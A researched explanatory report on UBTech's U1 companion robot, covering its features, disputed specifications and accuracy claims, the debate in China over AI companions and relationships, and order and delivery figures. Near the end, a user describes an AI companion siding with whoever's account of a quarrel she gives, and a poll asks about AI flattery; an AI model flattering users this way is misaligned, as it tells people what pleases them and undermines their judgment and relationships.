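# The debate in China over UBTech's U1 companion robot and human relationships

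## What is the U1 and what can it do?

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin and a realistic face. The Shenzhen company UBTech launched it on 30 June 2026 and sells it as a companion. It does no housework, and the main version for private buyers cannot walk. Since advance sales opened on 2 June, people in China have argued over whether such a robot is progress or a threat to real relationships, and much of that argument depends on what the robot can do.

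A companion robot is designed mainly to provide company through talk, expression and touch, rather than to do physical work. An AI companion is a chat or voice program, usually without a body, that plays the role of a lasting friend or partner on a phone. The two overlap in the U1, which runs an AI companion that customers could also talk to in a phone app from launch day. Customers who buy the robot pay extra for the body. 谢 (2026) writes in the Zhejiang Daily article *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台 你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗* that chat on a screen has words and a voice but no gaze, facial expression or physical presence.

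Companions are meant to help with loneliness and social isolation, which are different problems. Loneliness is the painful feeling of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation means having little actual contact with other people, whether or not one minds. A student in a crowded dormitory, for example, can be lonely without being isolated. Using a companion can also lead to emotional dependence, in which a person needs a particular companion to cope with their feelings, so that its absence distresses them or they find it hard to limit their use. In its launch release, UBTECH (2026) made its case by citing China's 90 million adults who live alone and 118 million older people whose children have left home. These figures describe households and don't show how many of these people are lonely or socially isolated.

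### From factory robots to UWORLD

UBTech, which James Zhou founded in 2012, moved into companion robots from industrial robotics, where it built its best-known products, the Walker humanoids. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, and they brought in 820 million of its 2 billion yuan in revenue. The company still loses money, with a 2025 loss of 703 million yuan according to 雷达财经's *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026).

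UBTech itself said in January 2026 that its latest factory robot, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a German institute that studies China. A robot that only has to hold a conversation doesn't need to match a worker's output. Industry insiders took roughly this view in 东方财富网's *优必选仿生机器人开售，U1 Pro款深夜优惠1万元，有二次元玩家直言“一点吸引力都没有” 人形机器人家用场景为何难啃？* (2026), a report by the business paper National Business Daily. They saw companionship as an option for now, while factories are slow to adopt humanoids and the technology for housework is immature.

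李's *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元* reports that Zhou announced the consumer brand, UWORLD, on 20 May, less than six weeks before the launch. By launch day UBTech counted more than 13,000 orders, including refundable deposits.

### Three versions, and only one that walks

| Version | Body | Price in yuan | Height | Weight | Joints | Walks? | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | Head and torso | 119,800 | Not given | Under 14 kg | 24 active | No | None |
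| U1 Pro | Full body | 169,800 | Male 183 cm, female 168 cm | Male 42 kg, female 35.2 kg | 88 advertised | No | None |
| U1 Ultra | Full body | Female 880,000, male 990,000 | Male 183 cm, female 168 cm | Male 42 kg, female 35.2 kg | More than 60 active | Yes | None |

The cheapest U1 cost about US$17,650, converted at the 1 July exchange rate in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026). Only adults may buy a U1. The male and female Pro versions are named Nix and Una, though UBTech has said it is not marketing a boyfriend or a girlfriend, according to the technology news site TechNode's summary of a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

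The joint counts look inconsistent. UBTech's release gives the whole series 88 "degrees of freedom", meaning separate ways in which a part can move, but *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人* (文, 2026) lists 24 active (motor-driven) ones for the Lite and 60 or more for the Ultra. The 88 probably includes joints that an owner can bend by hand. That would explain why the Pro, which cannot walk, is listed with a higher number than the Ultra, which can dance. By comparison, a robot builder told 谢 that a human body has about 200 independently moving joints, more than 20 of them in the hand alone. The weights also look a little odd. The advance-sale page listed 42 and 35.2 kilograms before the Ultra was public, and 雷达财经 gives the same figures for the Ultra, even though the motors needed for walking would add weight. One set of figures may have been copied from the other.

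Whether the robot can walk matters more to a buyer than the count. Staff of UWORLD's shop on the retail site JD.com told National Business Daily that the Pro could not walk by itself or do housework, and that the company would announce any later upgrade. 李 (2026) likewise reported in *人形机器人踩上“百万级”门槛*, on the technology site DoNews, that the Ultra can run and jump but the Pro cannot walk. A buyer who wants a model that walks must therefore pay at least 710,000 yuan more.

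No version of the U1 cleans or cooks. UBTech's release lists "premium domestic service" among its uses, but 雷达财经 reports an insider's explanation that the phrase refers to family companionship. Zhou defended the prices, saying that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan was not expensive for a good-looking robot that could do housework and also meet emotional needs. The Pro falls within that price range but doesn't do housework. UBTech has been open about this limitation, and according to 文 it expects capable all-round home robots to take at least another five to ten years.

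### How it keeps company

Nearly everything known about how the U1 works comes from UBTech. 谢 gives the example of a person who comes home and says their boss told them off.

AFP's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) reports that the U1 has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest, and microphones. UBTech says that the robot has a warm body and can feel a user's heartbeat in a hug. It also says that the robot needs no wake word, the spoken signal that switches on an ordinary voice assistant. To speak unprompted, the robot presumably has to watch and listen whenever it is on.

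Next, emotion recognition software guesses the person's emotional state from their face, voice or words. Here it might label the emotion "hurt" or "angry". The guess and the person's words then go to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write a fitting reply. UBTech says a fast system reacts within about 500 milliseconds, while a slower one, with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), handles whatever requires more complex processing.

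If a user complains about their boss, an emotional model might reply that the user must feel badly treated. 谢 thinks today's models have learned only the phrasing of empathy, since the program does not itself feel that anyone was wronged. UBTech responds to this sort of criticism by pointing to the robot's memory. The robot stores what the user tells it, in encrypted form, so that it could ask the next week how things are going with the boss. The company markets the robot as a character that the owner raises and that understands its owner better the more they talk.

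Last, the robot's facial expressions have to match its speech. UBTech claims that the lips move within 20 milliseconds of the sound. Jiao Jichao, who heads its humanoid research, told Science and Technology Daily that motors move the head in 19 independent ways and produce more than 30 small expressions. *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？* (罗, 2026) reports that his team taught the robot which expression goes with which sentence by generating simulated people and matching speech to their faces, rather than by filming customers. The silicone skin makes this harder because it stretches unevenly over the steel mechanism, so the same motor movement does not always produce the same smile. Jiao says the head alone has 2,000 to 3,000 parts, 60 to 70% as many as an entire Walker S2.

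It is less clear where the robot's AI models run. Chang reports that the emotional model runs on a Rockchip RK3588 processor inside the robot and that user data stays on the device, but UBTech promises only "minimal cloud dependency" in its release. Even when heavily compressed, a model with 100 billion parameters needs around 50 gigabytes of memory, more than that chip supports. If the figure of hundreds of billions of parameters is right, the slower system almost certainly runs on UBTech's servers, at least in the cheaper versions, and some of what a user says in private must be sent there.

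### What "over 90%" could mean

UBTech says the U1 recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with an accuracy above 90%. *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (杜, 2026) attributes the claim to Michael Tam, who runs UWORLD. Much of the press repeated it without comment.

Even with such a figure, most of the robot's distress alarms could be false, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot judges its owner's mood at 1,000 moments, and the owner is in real distress at 20 of them. Suppose also that the software detects distress in 90% of those moments and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. The robot would catch 18 of the 20 moments of distress, but it would also raise 98 false alarms in the other 980. About one in six of its 116 alarms would be right.

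This imaginary robot is correct at 900 of the 1,000 moments, including the 18 moments of distress it caught and the 882 it rightly left alone, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A robot that never detected distress would be correct 980 times, and its maker could advertise 98%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than accuracy. If it fell from 10% to 1%, only about ten false alarms would remain, and nearly two in three alarms would be correct.

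None of this means that UBTech's figure is bad. If the company tested 20 emotions in equal numbers, blind guessing would score 5%, and 90% would be a remarkable result. If most of the test consisted of calm faces that the software labelled "calm", 90% would be close to worthless. To tell which, one would need to know:

- which emotional states the software distinguishes, and how often each came up in the test
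- who the test subjects were, and whether they were acting or really felt the emotion
- who decided the right answer, given that people often misread each other's faces
- how much light and noise there was, and how far away the person stood
- the rate of misses and of false alarms for each state, preferably from an outside tester

UBTech's release contains none of this information. Jiao's remark that the company cannot gather data from users on a large scale is reassuring about privacy, but it makes it more important to know whose faces were used to develop the software. Wang Wentao, a researcher at Chongqing University of Technology, told National Business Daily that emotional computing in home humanoids had so far reached only basic language processing. The article gives no measurements to support his view either.

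How much the errors matter depends on how the robot is used. In a living room, a needless "are you all right?" is a small nuisance, although 98 of them might lead some owners to turn the robot off. UBTech also lists elder care and psychological support among the U1's uses, and there a doctor would worry more about the two bad moments the robot missed than about the 98 false alarms.

### The films and the real thing

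UBTech's promotional films had led people to expect something close to a living person. At the launch, National Business Daily's reporter found that the robots could talk with visitors, but that some had unnatural expressions and replies were slightly delayed. Robots that walked on stage near the end of the three-hour event had a plainly mechanical gait. The robots also looked different from the pictures UBTech had put online, and some commenters complained that the goods didn't match the sample. 顾 (2026), who watched the live stream for a Hangzhou newspaper, reported in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思* that in a scene of two robots chatting with an old man or woman on a sofa, the robots spoke fluently but their faces were stiff, even though they blinked and turned their heads. Tam claimed at the launch that the U1 was more than 90% lifelike, a figure even harder to check than the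 one for emotions.

罗 had the opposite impression. In UBTech's exhibition area, the conversation had no delay, the blinking and small expressions looked natural, and the skin felt almost like a real person's. Both accounts could be accurate, because UBTech had more than 20 robots on show and National Business Daily criticised only some of them. But two newspapers separately complained about stiff faces, and most of 罗's article consists of UBTech's managers explaining their product, so the critics are probably closer to the truth.

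Many buyers could not tell whether the robots on the catwalk were Ultras or the far cheaper Pro they had reserved. National Business Daily asked UBTech but had no useful answer by the time it published. Given what the shop's staff said about the Pro, the robots that walked must have been Ultras, or at least not the Pro on sale.

Customisation was another disappointment. UWORLD's website offers a premium service that copies a particular person's shape and voice, but the JD.com shop told 顾 that ordinary buyers could choose only hair, clothes and make-up for now. The shop also does not accept no-reason returns after a robot ships, so a customer who finds the face stiff at home cannot return it for that reason.

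A few questions in a noisy hall cannot test the feature UBTech promotes most, a companion that improves over months of talk, as National Business Daily acknowledged. The launch therefore gave no evidence that the feature works. Owners will be the first to find out, but it was unclear on 28 September whether deliveries had started. UBTech said that day that it had begun shipping, while its own JD.com shop said it had not, according to 杨 (2026), in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*.

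### Two to four hours

The battery drew the most ridicule. A full charge lasts two to four hours in every version, from the Lite to the Ultra, which costs nearly a million yuan (杨, 2026, *售价百万的机器人伴侣续航只有四个小时*). Critics objected that the battery would not last a night. The robot builder who spoke to 谢 added that the casing tends to get hot while charging, and thought it too early to talk of round-the-clock company.

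UBTech replied that two to four hours is typical of full-size humanoids across the industry. An expert cited in 杨's article agrees, but his comparison is with robots that have two legs and two arms. Walking uses a lot of power, and the Pro doesn't walk and the Lite has no legs, so the comparison is a weak defence for either of them. It is a stronger one for the Ultra. A robot that stays in one place could be plugged in, but UBTech's reply, as TechNode reported it, left open whether the U1 can keep talking while it charges.

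## What did people in China disagree about?

顾 reports that people had been arguing about the ethics of the U1 since advance sales opened on 2 June, four weeks before the launch. At that point buyers had little more than promotional pictures and films to go on. People online joked that the hero of an otome game and a female idol had walked into real life. (Otome games are romances, played mostly by women, in which handsome characters court the player.) The adults-only rule on UBTech's website also drew a lot of comment, because the company was presenting the U1 as a companion for old people and an aid to psychological healing.

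By mid-June the story had reached South Korea, where Asia Business Daily's *Robot Instead of a Partner?* reported more than 3,800 orders in the first ten days. So the idea of the U1 as a substitute for a partner was circulating two weeks before the launch.

### The price shock of 30 June

*99万的AI伴侣只卖给成年人，优必选先给自己出难题* (唐辰同学, 2026), a column on DoNews, repeated a joke that the U1's top model costs far more than the bride price (the money a groom's family gives the bride's) in most of China. Even in Jiangxi, a province known for high bride prices, the same money would cover one with some left over. The joke only works if people already think of the robot as an alternative to getting married.

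It is also a little unfair. UBTech said a few days later that it intends the Ultra mainly for businesses, according to 快科技's *99万机器人伴侣续航撑不过一晚引热议* (2026). A household would therefore more likely buy the Lite or the Pro, but 唐辰同学 thought even the Lite cost more than a bride price.

Reporters interviewed few potential buyers. One was a 40-year-old woman nicknamed Bantang, who lives alone in Hangzhou and plays otome games. She told the reporter, Xie, that she had paid the 3,000-yuan deposit because the films were so lifelike and she wanted to know what a robot's company felt like. When she saw the official price, she said she would think about it a bit longer.

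Other people doubted the robot itself. 顾 quotes a live-stream comment that it looked like a person from far away and like a machine up close. 唐辰同学 repeats the technology site Huxiu's verdict that the U1 has a human shape but no human feel. Huxiu found the skin cold to the touch, although UBTech advertises a warm body. The column also describes lips slightly out of sync with the speech and compares the launch to a crowdfunding event.

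### The Global Times report of 2 July

Two days after the launch, Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) asked whether AI companions were a cure for loneliness or a threat to real relationships. Its reporters mentioned the audience's surprise at the prices and quoted three social media posts without naming the posters.

One user of Weibo, a microblogging platform, thought the era of personal robots may have begun "quietly, and right now". The user was excited about machines that understand their surroundings, find their way through real environments and do physical tasks. Most of that doesn't apply to the household U1 models, so the post is better evidence of enthusiasm for robots in general than for the U1.

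The second was from a woman on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform also known as RedNote. She wrote that she would gladly buy the robot if it gave her emotional support, reminded her to take her medication and called the emergency services when she fell ill. She said a companion that would never betray or abandon her was worth the price, especially since she could choose its looks.

Her post comes closest to a real case for buying a U1, but that case depends partly on whether the robot can give medication reminders and call an ambulance, which Global Times does not report. A phone can do the first, and some watches can do the second, for a tiny fraction of the price. The emotional support and loyalty would have to justify the rest of the money. UBTech used loyalty to sell the robot. "It will never betray you," Michael Tam promised at the launch, according to GeekWire. She may have arrived at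 the same words by herself, or she may have been repeating an advertisement. The choice of looks was also narrower than she seems to have thought.

Global Times then reported a warning that emotional companions could lead users into unhealthy dependence and further erode human contact. It attributed the warning only to "some" and quoted no one.

The third post, also from Weibo, was more about people than robots. The user wrote that buyers may pay close to a million yuan for a partner who is endlessly gentle and compliant, while people in real relationships often want to leave at the first sign of friction. The user asked whether this is progress or whether people are losing the ability to build and keep relationships, which is almost the same question as the newspaper's headline. The user did not claim that robots cause the problem. Banning the robot would help only if it makes people worse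 at handling friction, rather than being a symptom of a problem they already had.

### Commentary in the following weeks

The newspapers' opinion writers were mostly sceptical, though about different things. Chen Bai's *机器人伴侣* (2026), published on 4 July by the business newspaper Economic Observer, argued that the robots fell far short of what people had imagined. People had wanted Samantha, the AI lover in the film *Her*, and got something that any normal person could see was still a toy. Chen found the robots' eyes empty and attributed the discomfort to the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people feel at a thing that is almost human but wrong in the details. Chen also argued that real homes are messier than a stage, and that a wrinkle in the carpet, a lost internet connection or a slow sensor could leave an expensive robot helpless. The carpet, however, is a danger only to the Ultra.

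Chen also claimed that emotional company and personal care are technically much harder than productive work. Industry insiders told National Business Daily nearly the opposite, but the two sides seem to have different standards in mind. For some years, it has been easier for a machine to hold a pleasant conversation than to clear a table. Chen meant companionship like that of a spouse or a good nurse, which is harder than either. UBTech promises something close to this in its advertising, so it is fair to judge the U1 by that standard.

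The commentary ends with Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean sends a man a perfect copy of his lover and he comes to see her as a mirror of his own pain. Chen advises people to stop looking for perfect mirrors and work on rebuilding the connection between people in an imperfect human world. The advice is appealing, but Chen doesn't suggest how to do this, and somebody like Bantang could reasonably ask what she should do in the meantime.

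Gu Mengmeng's *头啖汤评论* (2026) took a more practical line on 7 July. Writing for Southern News Network, a news site in UBTech's home province of Guangdong, Gu argued that lifelike robots will inevitably enter ordinary people's lives, but that people can set proper norms before the robots become common. Inevitability is the weak part of this argument, because thousands of refundable deposits are far from millions of people living with robots. But the conclusion doesn't really depend on it. If there is even a fair chance that such robots spread, it's easier to agree on rules while few people own one.

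Chen's description of an ethical "vacuum" was too strong, because some rules already existed. Five government bodies had published the Interim Measures, which cover AI services that imitate people, two months before the U1 went on advance sale. The state then went further in the direction Gu wanted by issuing ethics guidance for the development of intelligent robots, as Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reported on 1 December.

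In *优必选*, an essay published on the Economic Observer's website on 27 July, Ai Lingxin (2026) criticised UBTech's business rather than its product. Ai objects that UBTech is selling to the people most likely to become attached, such as those who live alone or have lost a child. Ai argues that lonelier customers find it harder to leave, and that the company earns more from them. If Ai is right, UBTech could not answer the criticism by fixing the robot's stiff faces, because a better robot would be more worrying.

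### The wider discussion of virtual partners

From July into the autumn, much of the discussion was about AI companions on phones, which have far more users than the U1 ever will. *向AI追问“你爱我吗”* (赵, 2026) described a year spent following 72 young people with AI partners. All of them tested their partner's loyalty to some degree. Some pretended to have lost their memory so that the AI would try to win them back, and others invented a rival. Some asked whether it would still choose to love them if it were not bound by its programming. One user explained that they wanted proof because they longed to be loved, but common sense made them doubt it.

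These people knew at least some of the time that they were dealing with a machine, which is evidence against the view that users simply mistake it for a person. 赵, a professor at Zhejiang University, thinks such testing can help people understand their own needs, but warns that it can also turn into control or into taking out bad moods on the machine. The study covered 72 young users and gave no figures for how many behaved in each way, so it shows which kinds of behaviour occur but not how common they are.

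When a company withdrew an old version of a popular model in 2025, many users lost a partner overnight, and some mourned online for their "cyber late husbands", according to 赵. In July 2026, the companies behind the AI assistants Doubao and Qianwen announced that they would drop the assistants' agent features, and NetEase Cloud Music announced that it would close its companion app Miaoshi, according to 工人日报's *AI陪伴* (2026), a report in the trade-union newspaper Workers' Daily. So the companion the Xiaohongshu user described, which never abandons anyone, does not exist yet. If UBTech shut down the U1's service, an owner would keep the robot's body but perhaps not much of its character.

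In the same report, Chen Youhua, a sociologist at Nanjing University, compared AI companionship to a sugar substitute, which is sweet but has no nutrition. He thinks it relieves loneliness only superficially, and that relying on it for a long time makes people less tolerant of complicated human relationships. He still accepts using it for practice, as long as people limit the time and then talk to friends and family.

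On 6 September, Wang Yun's *机器人设计应建立“柔性的接口”* (2026) in the People's Daily brought the discussion back to robots with bodies. Wang, who heads a school of industrial design, had watched a home companion robot walk through the crowd at the World Robot Conference and seen the people beside it take half a step back. He thought they had moved before consciously deciding to, and he did not call it fear. He wants designers to close the gap with soft materials and rounded shapes, and he praised a plush robot with expressive eyes. This is one anecdote about a robot he does not name, but it suggests that a companion robot need not try to pass for human, an option the debate over the U1 mostly left out.

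### Five questions in one argument

The question "progress or threat?" combines at least five questions, and most people in the debate answered only one or two of them. Several of the answers below are about phone apps and may not apply to a robot.

| Question | Leaning yes | Leaning no, or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth the money? | The Xiaohongshu user, on conditions | Bantang; the people joking about bride prices |
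| Does it work? | 罗, at UBTech's own exhibition | Huxiu; Chen Bai |
| Does it help the lonely? | Chen Youhua, on the surface (phone programs) | Industry people who told 谢 that AI company may be a false idea |
| Does it harm the user? | The unnamed critics in Global Times; Ai | 赵, where users reflect on what they are doing (phone programs) |
| Does it harm relationships? | Bai Huiren, a philosopher who spoke to 顾, if use becomes widespread | Shu Kexin, a student who keeps AI and friends apart (phone programs) |

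In *AI进入大学生社交圈* (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026), Shu says she confides in a chat character who plays a criminal psychologist, because her friends are her own age and she doesn't want to burden them. She still goes to her friends for blunt truths. She thinks the character and her friends serve different purposes and neither replaces the other. She therefore answers yes to the third question and no to the fifth.

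Some users described both benefits and drawbacks of talking to AI. A 60-year-old woman surnamed Zhai told Workers' Daily (工人日报) that she was touched when her AI remembered her favourite singer. She also said that a day without it now feels incomplete and that she has gradually become less keen on talking to people. A young woman identified as Liu Neng finds AI a useful outlet when she is angry. But when she described a quarrel with her boyfriend, it took her side, and when she described the same quarrel from his point of view, it took his. She concluded that it was looking after its relationship with her rather than her relationship with her boyfriend.

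Some criticisms fit together less well. Critics who mock the robot and also fear for marriage need to explain how both can be right, since a cold-skinned toy whose battery dies before midnight seems unlikely to replace many husbands and wives. They can say their fears are about a later, better robot, as Chen Bai does explicitly by raising the ethical worries on the assumption that the technology one day works. They can also point out that a companion doesn't have to be good to be habit-forming, since Zhai's companion has no body at all.

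The price matters for the fifth question too. UBTech wants to be able to build 50,000 lifelike robots in 2026. Even if it sold all of them to people living alone, fewer than one in 2,500 of the 127 million one-person households that Xie cites would have one. Robots that rare could greatly help or harm their owners without visibly changing how people in China treat each other. That would change only if Zhou is right that mass production will bring the price down.

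### Did the quotes represent public opinion?

Three anonymous posts cannot show what people in China think. Global Times does not report how many posts its reporters read, how they chose these three or how many people liked or shared them. One writer was impressed, one was willing to buy the robot and one was worried. That balance may reflect how reporters build an article more than how opinion was divided.

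Chen Bai, who summarised the online reaction two days later, listed people shocked by the price, people who doubted the robot's performance and lifelikeness, and people worried about safety and privacy. Chen discussed human relationships as a personal concern, not as one of the online reactions. Global Times put relationships in its headline and left out privacy. Price is the only complaint on both lists. *Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robots Went Viral*, in The World of Chinese, traces the controversy to the price tags and to UBTech's vision of robot companionship. So it's fairly safe to believe that the price annoyed a lot of people. Some people were certainly worried about relationships, since 顾 reports an ethical dispute from early June, but nobody has shown that this was the main concern.

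Global Times also belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, and its English edition is written for readers abroad. That doesn't mean it invented the posts, but pride in the technology and concern about dependence were both safe to print, because the government supports the robot industry and had just written rules against emotional dependence on AI. Much of the later commentary also came from party or state outlets. Weibo and Xiaohongshu remove posts that break China's content rules, including sexual posts, so some of the frankest opinions about a life-size, adults-only robot with silicone skin were probably unavailable to quote.

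There appears to be no published survey of what people in China think of companion robots. The closest thing to one is a survey Ai cites of 1,502 people in early 2026, before the U1 went on sale. Asked what they most looked forward to in a humanoid robot, 53.1% chose housework. That suggests weaker demand for the U1, which does no housework, though people who chose housework may also want company.

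China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, ran three polls that come near the subject without reaching it:

- In July, 77% of 1,078 respondents, mostly students, said they chatted with AI at least occasionally to relax or share feelings. Only 16% gave the lack of a suitable friend as a reason for confiding in it, while 53% said that it was always online, according to 刘 and colleagues.
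- In September, 72.5% of 1,333 young people expected robots to do most housework in future, as 戴瑶 (2026) reported in *未来家务大都靠机器人？*. The published results include nothing about company.
- In November, 73.4% of 1,334 respondents thought that flattery from AI reduces people's ability to empathise, negotiate and work through arguments, according to 王 (2026), in *超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服*.

The November figure gives the worried Weibo user less support than it seems to, because it combines the 24.8% who thought flattery would definitely have this effect with the 48.6% who said that it might, but not by much. About three in four people did not expect serious damage. On a related question, 45.7% agreed that talking to AI makes people surer that they are right in a conflict and less willing to make up, 25.6% disagreed and the rest couldn't say.

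The poll also included few older people, though UBTech promotes the U1 partly as a way to help those whose children have left home. 王 lists 1.5% of respondents as born in the 1960s and none as born earlier. Hardly anyone in the wider public debate seems to have asked older people whether a robot should keep them company.

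## What do the reservations show about demand?

UBTech says customers had ordered 13,361 U1 robots by launch day, more than twelve times the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. An online order, however, only reserved a place in the queue to buy a robot, with a 3,000-yuan deposit. Most customers who ordered online paid the deposit before they knew the robot's price.

### How the count grew

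UBTech published a new count of reservations every few days after advance sales opened on JD.com. Gasgoo's *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units* (2026) gives more than 1,000 after three days and 2,110 after six. The count passed 3,000 in eight days, according to TechNode's report of 10 June, and reached about 3,800 after ten.

Advance orders for the U1 sped up over time, whereas orders for a new gadget often come in a rush and then tail off. They averaged about 380 a day over the first ten days and about 500 a day over the remaining nineteen. UBTech's promotional films, which it began releasing on 6 June, may have brought in more customers. The company may also have changed what it counted, since the early figures were for JD.com and the final one included offline orders. If JD.com had continued at 380 a day, it would have supplied about 11,000 orders by the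 launch, leaving some 2,300 for all other channels. UBTech gave only a combined total, so this split is a guess.

The press reported several different order totals on launch day and the day after. At 14:35 on launch day, Zhou announced that orders had passed 10,000, according to *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (王, 2026). About three hours later, the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported more than 13,000 orders, online and offline combined, in *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付*. The next day, TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) quoted Zhou as saying more than 11,000. The exact figure of 13,361 also dates from the launch, although UBTECH put "more than 10,000 orders" at the top of its own press release.

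These figures are consistent, because 13,361 is more than 10,000, 11,000 and 13,000. The 11,000 is a little odd, since it was also supposed to cover every sales channel, but Zhou may have been using an older count. A bigger problem is that every figure comes from UBTech. humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* points out that the company did not say how many of the orders were paid. UBTech also had a reason to publish the highest number it honestly could. Its shares rose by more than 18% at one point on launch day and closed 7.48% higher.

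The comparison with 2025 is also less impressive than it looks. The 1,079 robots were actual sales, and they brought in about 760,000 yuan each. Comparing orders with orders is fairer. UBTech's Walker humanoids attracted orders worth nearly 1.4 billion yuan in 2025, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026). If every U1 order came with a deposit, those deposits would total about 40 million yuan. This compares down payments with the full value of orders, but most U1 customers had put only the down payment at risk.

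### What a reservation committed a buyer to

A reservation committed a buyer to very little. The advance-sale page offered a male and a female full-body robot but showed no price, and it did not include the Lite or the Ultra. Customers who reserved on 2 June did not learn until 30 June that the full-body Pro would cost 169,800 yuan.

They then had about two weeks to change their minds. UBTech refunded deposits unconditionally until 15 July, according to Qi Xiao's *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水* (2026), an article on the business site TMTPost. A reservation therefore gave customers the right to buy the robot later, with no obligation and at almost no cost. A customer who reserved on the first day and cancelled on the last would have tied up 3,000 yuan for six weeks, losing about five yuan in interest at 1.5% a year.

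The deposit was also small compared with the price, at 2.5% for a Lite, 1.8% for a Pro and 0.3% for a male Ultra. Still, 3,000 yuan is enough to buy a decent phone, so the deposit would have put off people who were only clicking for fun.

The balance was also due on 15 July, so anyone still in the queue the next day should have paid the full price for a robot that might not arrive until December. The number of people who did so would be a good measure of demand. UBTech certainly knows that number, but had not published it as of 23 September, when Qi's article appeared.

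UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 133.3 million yuan of contract liabilities, which is money customers have paid for goods they haven't received. That was 42.2 million yuan more than six months earlier. Deposits from 13,361 reservations would total 40.1 million yuan, so they may explain most of the increase, but the accounts don't confirm this.

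The match could easily be a coincidence. The same line covers customers' advance payments for factory robots and everything else UBTech sells, and it also includes a maker of garden machinery and car parts that UBTech took over in the spring. Refundable deposits might instead belong under "other payables", which fell by 46.9 million yuan, or JD.com might have been holding the money. The accounts are consistent with either UBTech's count or a much lower one.

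### What if one in five paid?

The number of completed sales is unknown, so the table below shows scenarios rather than forecasts. The scenarios assume that all 13,361 orders were reservations and that every buyer chose the same version.

| Share of reservations that become sales | Robots | Compared with 2025 sales of 1,079 | Revenue if all are Lites | Revenue if all are Pros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
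| All | 13,361 | 12.4 times | 1.6 billion yuan | 2.27 billion yuan |
| One in five | About 2,670 | 2.5 times | 320 million yuan | 454 million yuan |
| One in ten | About 1,340 | 1.2 times | 160 million yuan | 227 million yuan |
| One in twenty | About 670 | 0.6 times | 80 million yuan | 113 million yuan |

If only about 8% of the reservations became sales, the U1 would match the number of full-size humanoids UBTech sold in 2025. The company could therefore truthfully announce that the U1 had outsold them even if more than nine in ten reservations never led to a purchase. But if one in ten customers with a reservation bought a Lite, UBTech would earn only about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from full-size humanoids.

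The 2025 total is also becoming outdated as a comparison, because UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly factory robots. The company listed none of them under consumer products, as expected, since U1 deliveries had not begun.

Revenue depends heavily on the mix of versions, because one male Ultra brings in as much as eight Lites. No split between the versions is known. Most of the orders could not have been divided by version on launch day, because the people who reserved in June had chosen only between a male and a female robot.

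### What shrank by eighty percent

On the advance-sale page, UBTech told customers to expect deliveries to begin by 15 September. At the launch it set the date at 16 September, and Zhou said he would try to deliver every robot by the end of the year.

About two months later, on the results call in late August, UBTech's chief financial officer, Zhang Ju, said the company could deliver about 1,500 to 2,000 U1s in 2026. Qi's headline, which says that deliveries had shrunk by eighty percent, refers to this drop in expected deliveries. UBTech did not say that orders had fallen. The earlier figure of 13,361 and the new range both come from the company, and the drop between them is 85% to 89%. Zhou had only promised to try, but a company that lowers its target this much two months after announcing it either planned badly or never expected to meet it.

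The half-year results suggest that Zhou's delivery target was unrealistic from the start. In them, UBTech mentions an annual production target of 10,000 full-size humanoids. Unless that target excludes the U1, Zhou was hoping to deliver more U1s in six months than the company planned to build of all its full-size humanoids in a year. UBTech's goal of having the capacity to build 50,000 lifelike robots in 2026 looks even further off, since 2,000 would be 4% of that. Capacity can exceed output, but a company with spare capacity on anything like that scale would not need to ration its robots.

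UBTech blamed manufacturing. The U1 needs a new production process for its silicone skin and tiny motors, and Zhou has said workers still finish some details by hand. *优必选首获消费级大单* (2026), a summary of brokers' research by the Chinese financial site CFi, adds that too much of the skin fails inspection, the supply of special motors is unreliable and a factory in Guangxi opened late. CFi does not name the brokers, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the company's explanation. A face that moves convincingly is hard to make, and nobody has much experience mass-producing one.

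A real production problem could still hide a shortage of buyers. The new delivery figure is 11% to 15% of the orders. UBTech would deliver about 2,000 robots whether 15% or 90% of customers had paid in full. If only 5% had paid, the company would have had too few buyers but could still have blamed the factory. As Qi notes, outsiders cannot tell whether the cut was related to the quality of the orders.

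The delay could also reduce later demand by keeping the price up. UBTech cut the cost of parts for its Walker S2 factory robot from about 350,000 yuan to 180,000 as deliveries grew, according to research by Daiwa Securities that Qi cites. The robot's average price fell from 700,000–800,000 yuan to 600,000. The U1 would probably need a similar fall in costs to reach ordinary households, which will be harder at 2,000 robots a year.

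### Who got the first robots?

In late September a report circulated that deliveries of the Pro had slipped to 30 November. UBTech denied the report to 杨 on the 28th, while its JD.com shop was saying that no robots had shipped. UBTech added that it was shipping in batches, in the order customers had booked.

Both answers could be true if the first robots went to customers who had not bought through JD.com. According to Qi, deliveries did begin on 16 September, and the first customers were three businesses:

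- Yongda, a car dealership group in Shanghai
- Boshi, a Beijing group that mainly sells Mercedes cars
- Galaxy, a robot theme park in South Korea

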